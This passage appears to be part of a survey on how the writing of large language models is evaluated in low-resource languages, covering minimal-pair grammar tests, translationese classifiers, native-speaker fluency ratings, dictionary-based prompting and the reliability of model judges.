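A newer test, *TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026), does compare probabilities and covers more than agreement. It has 1,248 sentence pairs in Tatar, a Turkic language with about five million speakers. The errors imitate the influence of Russian and English where possible. For example, Tatar speakers say the equivalent of "five book", and the incorrect sentence has "five books".

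| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TATlit, trained only on Tatar | 478 million | 97.5% |
| Goldfish, trained only on Tatar | 125 million | 97.4% |
| Tweety, a Mistral model adapted to Tatar | 7 billion | 95.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 92.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 88.9% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 81.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 80.3% |

Of the four large models, only Qwen3 officially supports Tatar, yet Gemma 4 and Llama 4 outperformed it. GPT-OSS also generated Kakugo's fine-tuning text, so if it handles grammar as poorly in other small languages as it does in Tatar, that text could easily contain its mistakes.

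The sentences are literary, which favors TATlit because it was trained on literature. The bigger weakness is that the list of grammatical topics is derived from the English test. It leaves out vowel harmony, the rule that the vowels in a suffix must match the stem, even though Saetov and Gaynullin say this is what Tatar speakers notice first. It is left out because breaking the rule produces a non-word, and their method allows only real words.

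### Letting language models check the pairs

Someone has to check that speakers prefer the sentence labelled correct. Human judges are slow, expensive and hard to find for a small language, so using a language model instead is appealing. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested this replacement on 348 English pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs that already had individual human judgments. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked every pair, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately.

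When choosing between the English sentences, the models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But most labels are right, so a checker that nearly always accepts the label will score well. Its purpose is to catch the bad pairs, those whose label at least half of the judges rejected. The models caught between 9% and 20% of them, while a single person caught 47%.

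False alarms from the model-based checks are a bigger problem. Tang and Qu ran ten smaller open models on both tests and looked only at pairs whose label most people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on pairs that Gemini's ratings had flagged as doubtful than on pairs the ratings had accepted. Removing every flagged pair raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random did not change it. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred *copinages* to *plugs* as the subject of a sentence about a broadcast. Six of the seven model-based checks flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models got it right.

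Tang and Qu suspect that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text. If so, removing the pairs on which the checkers disagree with people also removes evidence of the models' mistakes. The effect was smaller when the test was repeated in Dutch, with a gap of 13.4 points and a gain of 1.6 points over random removal. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a filtered test can still show which model is best. But it makes all the models look closer to native speakers than they are.

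None of the three languages is low-resource. The bias could well be worse in a low-resource language such as Wolof, because a checker trained on little text in that language would rely more on its own tendencies. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

### Why choosing is easier than writing

Even a perfectly checked pair is a weaker test than having the model write, partly because the model passes however slightly it prefers the correct word. In the harbour example, it passed by giving *are* a probability of 0.06 and *is* 0.02. If it wrote the sentence itself, picking words in proportion to those probabilities, it would write *is* once for every three times it wrote *are*. A page with twenty such choices would then have about a 0.3% chance of containing no mistake. Developers usually adjust the sampling to favour likely words, which reduces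 the problem.

The test also gives the model most of the sentence. A person has already chosen the noun, the idiom and the word order, so the model only has to compare two endings. When the model writes, it has to choose all of these itself, and the right word competes with the whole vocabulary, including English words. A model might give the correct Wolof verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, but give a French word a higher probability than either.

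Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters seems to be better at recognizing correct Wolof than at writing it. It passed 84.7% of the Wolof pairs in MultiBLiMP, but when Lecorvé and colleagues had the unadapted model of the same size write Wolof, it scored no better than random text. The writing scores are a rough measure, but that alone can't explain such a large contrast. A model can probably pass some pairs just because the correct form is the more common word.

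A model that fails a minimal pair may still write well, since it can avoid constructions it gets wrong. But low accuracy on something as basic as agreement is a bad sign, because almost every sentence needs it.

### Measuring an English accent

Statistical tests start from text that the model has written. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, ask whether a group of native speakers could have produced a model's whole collection of texts. A single passive sentence in Chinese may look normal, but using the passive in every other sentence would look unnatural.

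Their lexical measure compares how often each word occurs. If $P$ is the distribution of words in the human texts and $Q$ the distribution in the model's texts, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\Vert Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\Vert M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\Vert M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\Vert M)=\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no words. Suppose a language has only two words, which people use equally often, but the model uses one of them 75% of the time. Then the words' frequencies in $M$ are 62.5% and 37.5%, the two $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ terms are 0.047 and 0.051, and the divergence is 0.049, or 4.9%.

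The syntactic measure compares sentence structures. A program called a parser turns each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. At first, each word's label is its part of speech. The method then updates every label to include those of the neighbouring words in the tree, and does so again, so that each label describes a growing piece of structure. The similarity of two trees $T_1$ and $T_2$ is the number of matching labels over all the rounds,

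$$K(T_1,T_2)=\sum_{h=0}^{2}\;\sum_{v_1\in T_1,\,v_2\in T_2}\delta\big(\ell_h(v_1),\ell_h(v_2)\big),$$

where $\ell_h(v)$ is the label of word $v$ after round $h$, and $\delta$ is 1 if two labels match and 0 otherwise. The divergence between the human and model sentences is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{K}_{\text{human, human}}+\overline{K}_{\text{model, model}}-2\,\overline{K}_{\text{human, model}},$$

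where each $\overline{K}$ is an average over pairs of sentences. If the model's sentences resemble human sentences as much as human sentences resemble each other, and the same goes for the model's own, the terms cancel.

Guo and colleagues had six models write descriptions of 3,722 Wikipedia subjects in English, Chinese and French. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The human figures come from comparing one set of human texts with another.

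| Language | Lexical, human | Lexical, Llama 3.1 | Syntactic, human | Syntactic, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.1% | 26.8% | 3.5% | 16.8% |
| Chinese | 25.9% | 33.3% | 2.9% | 10.3% |
| French | 24.3% | 31.5% | 3.2% | 11.3% |

Llama's vocabulary was about twice as far from the human figure in Chinese and French as in English. The syntactic scores cannot be compared across languages, because the parsers analyse some languages in more detail than others.

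Divergence alone cannot show that the accent is English, so Guo and colleagues also looked at particular patterns. Two adjectives joined by "and" appeared 37 times per 40,000 word sequences in native English, 4 times in native Chinese and 22 times in Llama's Chinese. The researchers picked such patterns as illustrations, so these figures do not show how common the influence is overall. They also tried to check their measures against human judgment, but the annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts. Nobody therefore knows how large a difference in divergence must be for a reader to notice it.

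### Does the output resemble a translation?

In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (August 2026) tested models more directly, by training a classifier to tell native writing from human translations and then running it on text that models had written. The study covers English, German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto, of which only Pashto is low-resource. Pashto has around 50 million speakers but is in class 1 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, while Greek is in class 3.

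For the four European languages, the reference texts were passages of about 2,000 tokens from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Half of the passages were native and half were translations, which for German, Spanish and Greek were from English. For Pashto, the reference texts were 500 extracts from Pashto Wikipedia and 500 human translations from English Wikipedia, each ten sentences long.

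The classifier uses surface features that earlier research had linked to translation:

- the number of different words relative to the total;
- average word and sentence length;
- the frequency of pronouns, punctuation and each function word (such as "the" or "also");
- sequences of up to three parts of speech;
- three-word sequences containing at least two function words.

It gives each feature a weight and adds them up. In German, frequent use of *auch* ("also") is the strongest sign of native writing, while *äußerst* ("extremely") points to a translation.

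The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, both well over a year old when the study appeared. They continued a parliamentary speech from its first sentence or, for Pashto, wrote the opening of a Wikipedia article from its title. As a check, they also translated human-written texts, and the classifier should recognise the results as translations.

| Language | Classifier accuracy on human texts | Gemini's translations recognised | Llama's translations recognised |
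|---|---|---|---|
| German | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.6% | 95.3% |
| Greek | 99.95% | 100% | 92.2% |
| English | 99.4% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| Pashto | 87.5% | 83.0% | 78.0% |

When the models wrote directly in German, the classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. Some English output also resembled translation, so part of the effect may come from how models write in any language. The team repeated the test on a version of Europarl limited to confirmed native speakers. In this version, the English output showed hardly any translationese, and the German rates were 18 to 26 points higher. This is fairly good evidence that these models wrote German with traces of translation.

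Greek and Pashto output resembled translation less than German and Spanish output did. If translationese simply increased as training text became scarcer, the reverse would be expected. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the models saw less translated text in Greek and Pashto, that freer word order leaves less room for English patterns to show, or that English interferes more with languages close to it.

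The Greek result is credible because the classifier works well on Greek. The Pashto result is much less reliable. The classifier missed about a fifth of the texts that the models had translated into Pashto, and some of the "native" Wikipedia articles may themselves be translations. Even a low score would not mean good Pashto, because the classifier detects only signs of translation, so a text full of other mistakes could pass as native.

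The cause is also unknown. The models may turn English-like internal representations into German, as the translation barrier hypothesis suggests, or they may imitate translated German in their training data, and the output would look much the same in either case.

Native speakers detected fewer signs of translation than the classifier did. The German annotator marked none of Gemini's sentences as translated and 37.5% of Llama's, and the Spanish annotator marked 28.6% for each model. These percentages are probably based on only seven or eight sentences each, and the annotators were members of the team. They also read single sentences, whereas the classifier could count how often *auch* appears across whole passages. The annotators mostly objected to odd words and word combinations, which suggests that models have learned to avoid the obvious signs of translation but not the subtle ones.

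### Why most small languages have no such test

Guo and colleagues left out low-resource languages because their measures need a reliable parser and plenty of native writing. Parsers are trained on treebanks, which are collections of sentences that linguists have analysed word by word. Universal Dependencies, the main source of treebanks, covered 168 languages in the version that Jumelet and colleagues used, including dead ones such as Gothic. Well over nine in ten of the languages that Joshi and colleagues classified therefore had no treebank there. The Pashto study instead used a program that labels parts of speech, but this program also had to be trained on text that people had labelled.

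Native writing is just as hard to find. The texts have to be numerous, similar in subject to what the model writes, and free of translation. Europarl meets these conditions reasonably well because the European Parliament records who said what and in which language, but most small languages have no comparable institution. Wikipedia is the obvious alternative for many of them, but it carries the same risk of hidden translations as in Pashto.

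Guo and colleagues argue that naturalness should not be a priority until models reach a basic level in these languages. That is reasonable where models still write nonsense, but less convincing for Tatar, where Gemma 4 already passes 92% of the grammar pairs and the next question is whether its sentences sound like natural Tatar.

Minimal pairs may be an easier way to test naturalness, since they need neither a parser nor a large corpus. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, by Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, pairs Swedish sentences that read like translations with idiomatic alternatives. The smaller models tested often preferred the translationese, but they chose the idiomatic sentence more often when the prompt left out the English original. A few good writers could build such a test for a language with no treebank, although it would measure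 what a model prefers and not what it writes.

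## Short texts rated by native speakers

The most direct way to test whether a model writes well is to show its writing to people who speak the language. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, from October 2026, did this for Vietnamese and five languages of Indonesia. Indonesian and Vietnamese have a fair amount of digital text. Javanese and Minangkabau have less, and Acehnese, from the northern end of Sumatra, has very little. Hitu, from the Maluku Islands, has so little that the researchers think it was absent from the models' training data. They infer this from the models' behavior, because none of the developers publishes that data.

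### What the speakers read

The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, all from the cheaper end of each company's range. They also tried Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, but dropped both after a trial in which their text was much less fluent. Each remaining model wrote five-word sentences, fifteen-word sentences and short paragraphs in response to three prompts:

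- a plain request, such as one for a sentence in Hitu about food;
- a request with a few example texts by a native speaker;
- a request with examples and a long list of dictionary words.

Each combination had 30 texts, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 30 = 810 texts per language. Two speakers separately rated every text from 1 to 5, seeing only the texts. A text rated 5 reads as though a proficient native speaker had written it. The instructions illustrate a 3 with "She went to market yesterday for buying apples for her family" and a 2 with "She go market yesterday buy apples for she family". Largely unintelligible texts, refusals and texts in the wrong language get a 1.

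The table gives the results for the plain request. The last column is the share of words missing from a dictionary of the language, which the researchers use to measure off-target text.

| Language | Five-word sentences | Fifteen-word sentences | Paragraphs | Words off-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 | 4.95 | 4.76 | 2.8% |
| Vietnamese | 4.67 | 4.74 | 4.72 | 1.5% |
| Javanese | 3.96 | 4.24 | 4.39 | 25.2% |
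| Minangkabau | 3.50 | 3.56 | 3.42 | 37.0% |
| Acehnese | 3.07 | 2.85 | 2.63 | 41.3% |
| Hitu | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 83.6% |

Fluency falls steadily from the languages with the most text to those with the least. English alone clearly doesn't give these models much fluency in Hitu. The source of what fluency they have in Minangkabau and Acehnese is harder to identify, because both languages share many words with Indonesian, as do Javanese and Hitu. Some of the transfer may have come from Indonesian.

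The Acehnese ratings drop by 0.44 from five-word sentences to paragraphs, while the Javanese ratings rise by the same amount and those for Vietnamese and Minangkabau hardly change. Longer texts give a model more chances to make a mistake, which may explain the Acehnese drop, but the study gives no reason for the Javanese rise. The two Javanese raters often disagreed (their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.33), though each figure in the table averages 90 texts, which should even out much of the disagreement. A "paragraph" here can be as short as three sentences and 25 words, so these ratings are almost no help in judging whether a page of text would be coherent.

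### Averages that hide the models

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of language. With the plain request, five-word sentences in Acehnese received an average rating of 4.60 for Gemini, 3.30 for GPT and 1.32 for Claude. Trying only Gemini or only Claude would therefore give a misleading impression of how well models in general write Acehnese.

Smaller studies also found large gaps between models. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), people graded 1,415 open-ended answers from eight models, partly on linguistic quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored well above the others overall, and the two smaller Llama models were in the bottom group. In *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026), a native Khmer speaker ranked short answers from four leading commercial models and two small open ones. The small models produced most of the answers ranked in the last two places.

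All of Claude's plain-request texts in Hitu scored 1. The six-language study prints two of them, both refusals in English that begin with Claude saying it doesn't know Hitu well enough. A refusal is more useful than invented Hitu but gets the same score, so a fluency average for a language like Hitu reflects both how badly a model writes and how often it declines to try.

A rating is also hard to interpret without knowing how the same raters would score a person's writing, and none of the 810 texts were written by people. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *High-quality Data-to-Text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages*, report ratings that included human-written texts. The task was to turn a few facts, for example about a company or a place, into a short text. Their system used GPT-3.5 to write the text in English, then Google Translate to translate it.

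| Language | Professional translators | GPT-3.5 with Google Translate | Next best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 3.28 | 3.25 | 2.67 |
| Maltese | 4.27 | 4.06 | 3.74 |
| Irish | 4.07 | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The differences between the first two columns are not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 wrote only English, so this result is mainly about Google Translate. It is useful here because Welsh readers gave professional translators 3.28, which means an average of 3.5 in Minangkabau could be close to what a person would get or far below it. This matters less for Indonesian, where the average of 4.99 is almost the maximum.

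Readers also can't tell from a single score what is wrong with a text. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), native speakers commented on Hindi, Telugu and Kannada text in Latin letters, which is how many people type these languages in messages. They complained most often about the wrong register, but also about sentences built on English patterns. They found Gemini 2.5 Flash too formal for the chatty prompts in all three languages. An overly formal sentence may contain no errors, so a rater looking mainly for mistakes could easily give it full marks.

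### Giving the model a dictionary

Many languages with almost no web text do have a dictionary. The third prompt in the six-language study puts part of one in front of the model, without any further training. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect a dictionary and give each entry a part of speech, an English equivalent, a definition and, where possible, an example sentence. For Hitu and Acehnese, Gemini extracted the entries from scanned pages.
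2. They estimate how common each word is. Nobody has counted word frequencies in Hitu, so they use the frequency of the English equivalent in Google Books.
3. A native speaker writes 40 sentences and five paragraphs and lists the dictionary entries that went into each.
4. For each new text, a program picks one of 20 topics at random and draws 300 words. Thirty come from roughly the 500 most common words in the dictionary. The other 270 come from the rarer words, but only from the quarter of them whose English equivalents are closest in meaning to the topic.
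5. The prompt shows the model three of the speaker's texts with their word lists, followed by the new list. It asks for a new text that uses whichever words fit naturally.

Restricting the rarer words to one topic gives the model a better chance of combining them sensibly. But the Hitu dictionary has only 1,347 entries, so the pool of rarer words on a topic can hold at most 212. The program is supposed to draw 270, so each Hitu prompt probably contains nearly the whole pool.

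| Language | Five-word sentences, examples only | Five-word sentences, examples and dictionary | Paragraphs, examples only | Paragraphs, examples and dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 | 4.97 | 4.99 | 4.81 |
| Vietnamese | 4.86 | 4.54 | 4.52 | 3.54 |
| Javanese | 4.27 | 3.74 | 4.23 | 3.81 |
| Minangkabau | 3.89 | 4.32 | 3.58 | 3.92 |
| Acehnese | 3.64 | 4.34 | 2.74 | 3.44 |
| Hitu | 2.28 | 3.39 | 2.12 | 2.83 |

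In Hitu, the full prompt raised the ratings of five-word sentences from 1.79 to 3.39 and of paragraphs from 1.61 to 2.83. These are large gains for models with little or no previous exposure to the language, but a paragraph rated 2.83 still has frequent mistakes. Ratings for Acehnese and Minangkabau also rose at every length. But ratings for Vietnamese paragraphs fell from 4.72 with the plain request to 3.54 with the full prompt, and those for Javanese paragraphs fell from 4.39 to 3.81.

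The raters blamed the dictionaries for these losses. The Vietnamese dictionary contained correct but unusual words and lacked some everyday ones. The Javanese one mostly describes the variety spoken in Yogyakarta, while the study's Javanese annotator speaks the Arekan dialect.

The results for individual models fit this explanation, since a dictionary seems to help a model that lacks the vocabulary and hinder one that already has it. In Acehnese, the prompt raised the rating of Claude's five-word sentences from 1.32 to 3.92, but Gemini's only from 4.60 to 4.73. In Minangkabau, the rating of Claude's fifteen-word sentences rose from 2.08 to 3.37, while Gemini's fell from 4.87 to 4.55.

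The words themselves may not account for all of the gain. Many dictionary entries include an example sentence, so the longer prompt also shows the model far more of the language in use. *Prompt and circumstance* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a team gave a model an entire grammar of Kalamang, a small language of Indonesian Papua, and the model's translations improved. Later work found that the improvement came from the book's example sentences, not its grammatical explanations. The six-language study didn't test a word list without examples.

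Unlike the plain request, the two longer prompts also tell the model that it is a linguistic expert in the language, which might by itself discourage refusals. The researchers chose settings such as the number of dictionary words by having annotators rate trial texts, an advantage the plain request didn't have.

The dictionary made the models' five-word Indonesian sentences more varied, a benefit that fluency ratings miss when raters score each sentence on its own. With examples alone, the sentences were almost perfect but repetitive. They scored 0.43 on a measure of variety, which is roughly the share of word sequences that are distinct and consist of dictionary words. With the dictionary, they scored 0.87.

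### What counts as off-target

The study calculates the off-target rate of a text as

$$\text{off-target rate}=\frac{\text{number of words that are not in the dictionary}}{\text{number of words in the text}}.$$

Claude wrote the Hitu sentence *Malole ma laka tarus nela* with the help of the dictionary, and it scored 5. If, hypothetically, the dictionary had every word in the sentence except *tarus*, the rate would be 1/5, or 20%, even though the whole sentence is good Hitu. The measure counts any word that the dictionary lacks, including names and inflected forms, and a dictionary of 1,347 entries lacks most of the words in any language.

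The rate can also be too low. Claude's refusal begins "I don't have reliable knowledge of the Hitu language", which has nine words. If one of them happened to be spelled like a Hitu word, the rate for this English text would be 8/9, or 89%. Claude's average for the plain request was 88%, so a few English words probably did match Hitu entries by accident. This must happen more often when a model slips into Indonesian, which shares a lot of vocabulary with neighbouring languages.

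The problem also occurs with larger dictionaries. The Javanese dictionary has more than 65,000 entries, yet a quarter of the words in texts that the raters scored at around 4 were counted as off-target. Some of these may have been Indonesian words that Javanese speakers use every day, but many were probably ordinary Javanese words that the dictionary doesn't list.

With the dictionary prompt, the rate was 9% or lower in every language and fell to 6% in Hitu. This is the weakest result in the study, though it looks like the most impressive, because the prompt supplies words from the same dictionary that is used to check the output. A model that strung those words together at random would score close to zero. The speakers' ratings are much better evidence that the Hitu improved, because speakers would have given a random string of Hitu words a 1.

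### Russian as a starting point for Bashkir

A model can also transfer from a language other than English. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) fine-tuned six models on 46.9 million tokens of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia written in Cyrillic. More than half of the documents came from Wikipedia. One of the models, YandexGPT-5-Lite, is a Russian-language model. Three native speakers rated 100 of the models' texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of the language. The table gives the mean score across the three criteria.

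| Model | Parameters | Tokens per Bashkir word | Perplexity | Bits per byte | Texts rated | Speakers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite | 8 billion | 3.80 | 3.29 | 0.462 | 11 | 3.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 4.81 | 2.90 | 0.549 | 11 | 2.52 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | not measured | 4.12 | 0.704 | 9 | 2.22 |
| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 7.80 | 2.69 | 0.917 | 23 | 1.75 |
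| GPT-2 base | 124 million | 7.80 | 2.49 | 0.844 | 23 | 1.68 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 7.80 | 2.33 | 0.784 | 23 | 1.36 |

YandexGPT did best on all three criteria, scoring 2.94 for grammar compared with Mistral's 2.12. The samples are tiny, but the difference between these two models is statistically significant on each criterion. Arabov and Khaybullina report that the larger difference between YandexGPT and Phi-3-mini is not significant, which is odd, since their confidence intervals for those two models don't overlap on any criterion.

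Mistral is the fairest comparison because it is almost the same size and was trained on the same Bashkir collection. The gap between the two models suggests that Russian is a better starting point than English, even though it is no more closely related to Bashkir. Russian does share an alphabet with Bashkir, which has also borrowed many Russian words. The result agrees with experiments by Foroutan and colleagues, in which Russian helped smaller Cyrillic-script languages more than English did when text in those languages was scarce.

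Differences in pretraining data could also explain the result. A developer who collects text from the Russian web will probably pick up more Bashkir, and more of its close relative Tatar, than one who collects mainly English, so YandexGPT may have been better at Bashkir before fine-tuning began. The models also use different tokenisers, which matters more than usual here because the team processed at most 128 tokens at a time. That is about 34 words of Bashkir for YandexGPT, 27 for Mistral and 16 for GPT-2.

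Arabov and Khaybullina also compared the tokenisers on Turkish, which, like Bashkir, builds long words out of many suffixes. The tokenisers used 3.00 to 3.75 tokens per Turkish word, compared with 2.92 to 7.80 per Bashkir word, so long words alone can't explain why some of them split Bashkir words into so many tokens. The researchers also rule out the script because every tokeniser can represent Cyrillic. This seems hasty, since a tokeniser may have all the letters but few longer tokens made from them.

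Perplexity can be badly misleading when models use different tokenisers. GPT-2 medium has the lowest perplexity of the six models but wrote the worst Bashkir. Bits per byte ranks the three larger models in the same order as the speakers did, but among the three small models it ranks GPT-2 medium first. This mismatch is probably because only 27% of the tokens GPT-2 medium generated were Bashkir, compared with more than half for the other two small models. Most of its other tokens were English. A model can learn to predict Bashkir when it is given Bashkir text to continue and still drift back into English when it writes by itself.

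### Kazakh and Mongolian, scored by a model

*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 human-translated questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. In the table, 100% means every answer received full marks.

| Language of question and answer | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| English | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| Kazakh | 65.5% | 89.0% |
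| Mongolian | 62.7% | 87.5% |

Beibitkhan calls this a "fluency illusion", in which the models sound right but get more facts wrong. The contrast looks slight for Kazakh, where accuracy drops 13 points and fluency drops 11. But the fluency scores came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and not from native speakers. It used a scale from 0 to 2, on which any answer in the wrong language got 0.

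One of the eight models, Aya Expanse from the Canadian company Cohere, was responsible for much of the drop. It often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related Turkic language. Beibitkhan recognised this from Kyrgyz words and from the absence of letters that only Kazakh uses. Its Mongolian was garbled. The published totals show how much this one model affected the average. Aya's overall score in Kazakh was 15.7%, the mean of its scores for accuracy, fluency and completeness, so its fluency score can't have been higher than 3 × 15.7 = 47.1%. The other seven models must then have averaged at least

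$$\frac{8\times 89.0-47.1}{7}\approx 95\%$$

for fluency in Kazakh. The same calculation gives at least 98% in Mongolian.

Without Aya, fluency held up much better than the averages suggest, and the contrast with accuracy may be real. But the scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish good Kazakh from excellent. Seven leading models might write Mongolian almost flawlessly, or Claude Sonnet might seldom detect stilted Mongolian. A panel of Mongolian readers could determine which is true in a few days.

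Beibitkhan also had the models translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Fluency stayed about the same, at 88.6% for Kazakh and 86.6% for Mongolian, but most models already had nearly full marks, so this test could hardly have shown an improvement. The total score rose for the two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. It fell slightly for the five models that Beibitkhan classes as English-first.

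### Hausa and Fongbe, with no reader at all

Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, compared Hausa, which has around 80 million speakers in West Africa, with Fongbe, which has about two million in Benin. They gave GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash 150 writing tasks in each language, including folktales, recipes, letters and conversations. They then used a language classifier to check whether each text was in the right language.

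| Model | Hausa texts recognised as Hausa | Fongbe texts recognised as Fongbe | Average length in Hausa | Average length in Fongbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 53% | 155 words | 119 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 63% | 32 words | 18 words |

Gemini's lead in Fongbe is hard to trust because its answers were so short. In a task where the models had to change subject halfway through, the classifier recognised 96% of Gemini's answers as Fongbe, but only 4% of them reached the minimum length of 20 tokens.

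Both models stayed in Fongbe more often when given stricter instructions, such as to paraphrase in Fongbe instead of switching to French when they didn't know a word. With such instructions, the classifier identified 88% of GPT's texts and all of Gemini's as Fongbe. GPT could evidently produce more Fongbe than it did by default, or at least more text that the classifier labelled as Fongbe.

These measures can only establish that a text looks like Fongbe. Written Fongbe marks tone with accents, so *kó* means "harvest" but *kò* means "build". The researchers found accents in at least 96% of GPT's texts for every type of task, but counting them doesn't show whether each one is on the right vowel. They say that evaluation by native speakers is essential. They also warn that the classifier may reject text that is mostly sound Fongbe with some French mixed in, so the 53% could understate how often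 GPT wrote usable Fongbe.

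## Whether language models can score fluency in place of native speakers

Even a large study can have speakers rate only a small part of what its models write. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* generated 54,000 texts in six languages and had speakers rate 4,860 of them, or 9%. It also needed someone in each language to write example texts, who had to have finished senior high school, lived for ten years where people speak the language, and have a parent who speaks it. Recruiting was especially difficult for the smallest languages.

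Scoring fluency with a language model costs much less than paying native speakers to do it. Researchers give the model the text, a rating scale and a description of what each score means, and it returns a number, sometimes with a short reason. They can also show it two texts and ask which is better. The scores are only useful if they resemble the ones native speakers would have given, and they can differ from those in more than one way.

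### Ranking well but scoring too high

Suppose that speakers and a judge rate the same five texts from 1 to 5. All the ratings here are invented.

| Text | Speakers | Judge | Judge minus speakers | Speakers' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 3.5 | +2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2.5 | 4.0 | +1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 4 |

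Rank correlation compares only the order of the texts. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are $n$ texts without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{5\times 24}=0.9.$$

The other two measures use the scores themselves. With $h_i$ for the speakers' score and $j_i$ for the judge's, the mean absolute error is the average size of the difference,

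$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_i|j_i-h_i|=\frac{2+2+1.5+1+0.5}{5}=1.4,$$

and the signed bias is the average difference with its direction kept,

$$\text{bias}=\frac1n\sum_i(j_i-h_i)=\frac{2+2+1.5+1-0.5}{5}=+1.2.$$

This judge puts the texts in nearly the right order, but it gives an average of 4.0 to texts that speakers rate at 2.8. The inflated scores may not matter for comparing how well two models write Irish, but they are a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know whether the Irish is any good, or whether it is worse than the same model's German.

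### Judges that read the language

In the six-language study, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the fluency of texts that speakers had already rated. The table also shows how well the two speakers of each language agreed with each other.

| Language | Rank correlation, judge and speakers | Rank correlation, the two speakers | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
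| Vietnamese | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.44 | +0.40 |
| Javanese | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.87 | +0.44 |
| Minangkabau | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.91 | +0.60 |
| Acehnese | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 | +0.58 |
| Hitu | 0.15 | 0.49 | 1.70 | +1.19 |

A judge can score texts accurately and still have a low correlation with native speakers. Its scores for the Indonesian texts were off by only 0.12 on average, but nearly all the texts scored close to 5, so tiny differences decided their order, and the two speakers hardly agreed on it either. The low correlation for Hitu does reflect a problem with the judge, because the speakers agreed moderately well with each other, while the judge's order was almost unrelated to theirs.

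The bias is more damaging for anyone comparing languages. Across all the texts they rated, speakers gave Indonesian an average of 4.93 and Hitu 2.32. With the judge's bias added, the averages become about 4.89 and 3.51, and the gap shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.4. A researcher with only the judge's scores would conclude that the models lose about half as much fluency in Hitu as they really do.

The Bashkir study used a panel of models instead of a single judge. For 100 texts, Arabov and Khaybullina compared the average scores of three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, with the average scores of three native speakers. The rank correlation was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence. For correctness of language, the criterion they connect most closely with fluency in Bashkir, it was 0.16, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

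The panel also used much less of the scale. Its average scores for the six models, across all three criteria, ran from 1.89 to 2.89, while the speakers' ran from 1.16 to 3.82. For correctness, the panel gave GPT-2 base 2.66 and YandexGPT 2.56, while the speakers gave them 2.33 and 3.82. The panel therefore overrated a weak model and greatly underrated the best one. Perhaps a judge that cannot tell good Bashkir from bad gives scores near the middle, which would overrate poor texts and underrate good ones. That would also fit the Hitu results, where most of the texts were poor, but neither study tested this explanation.

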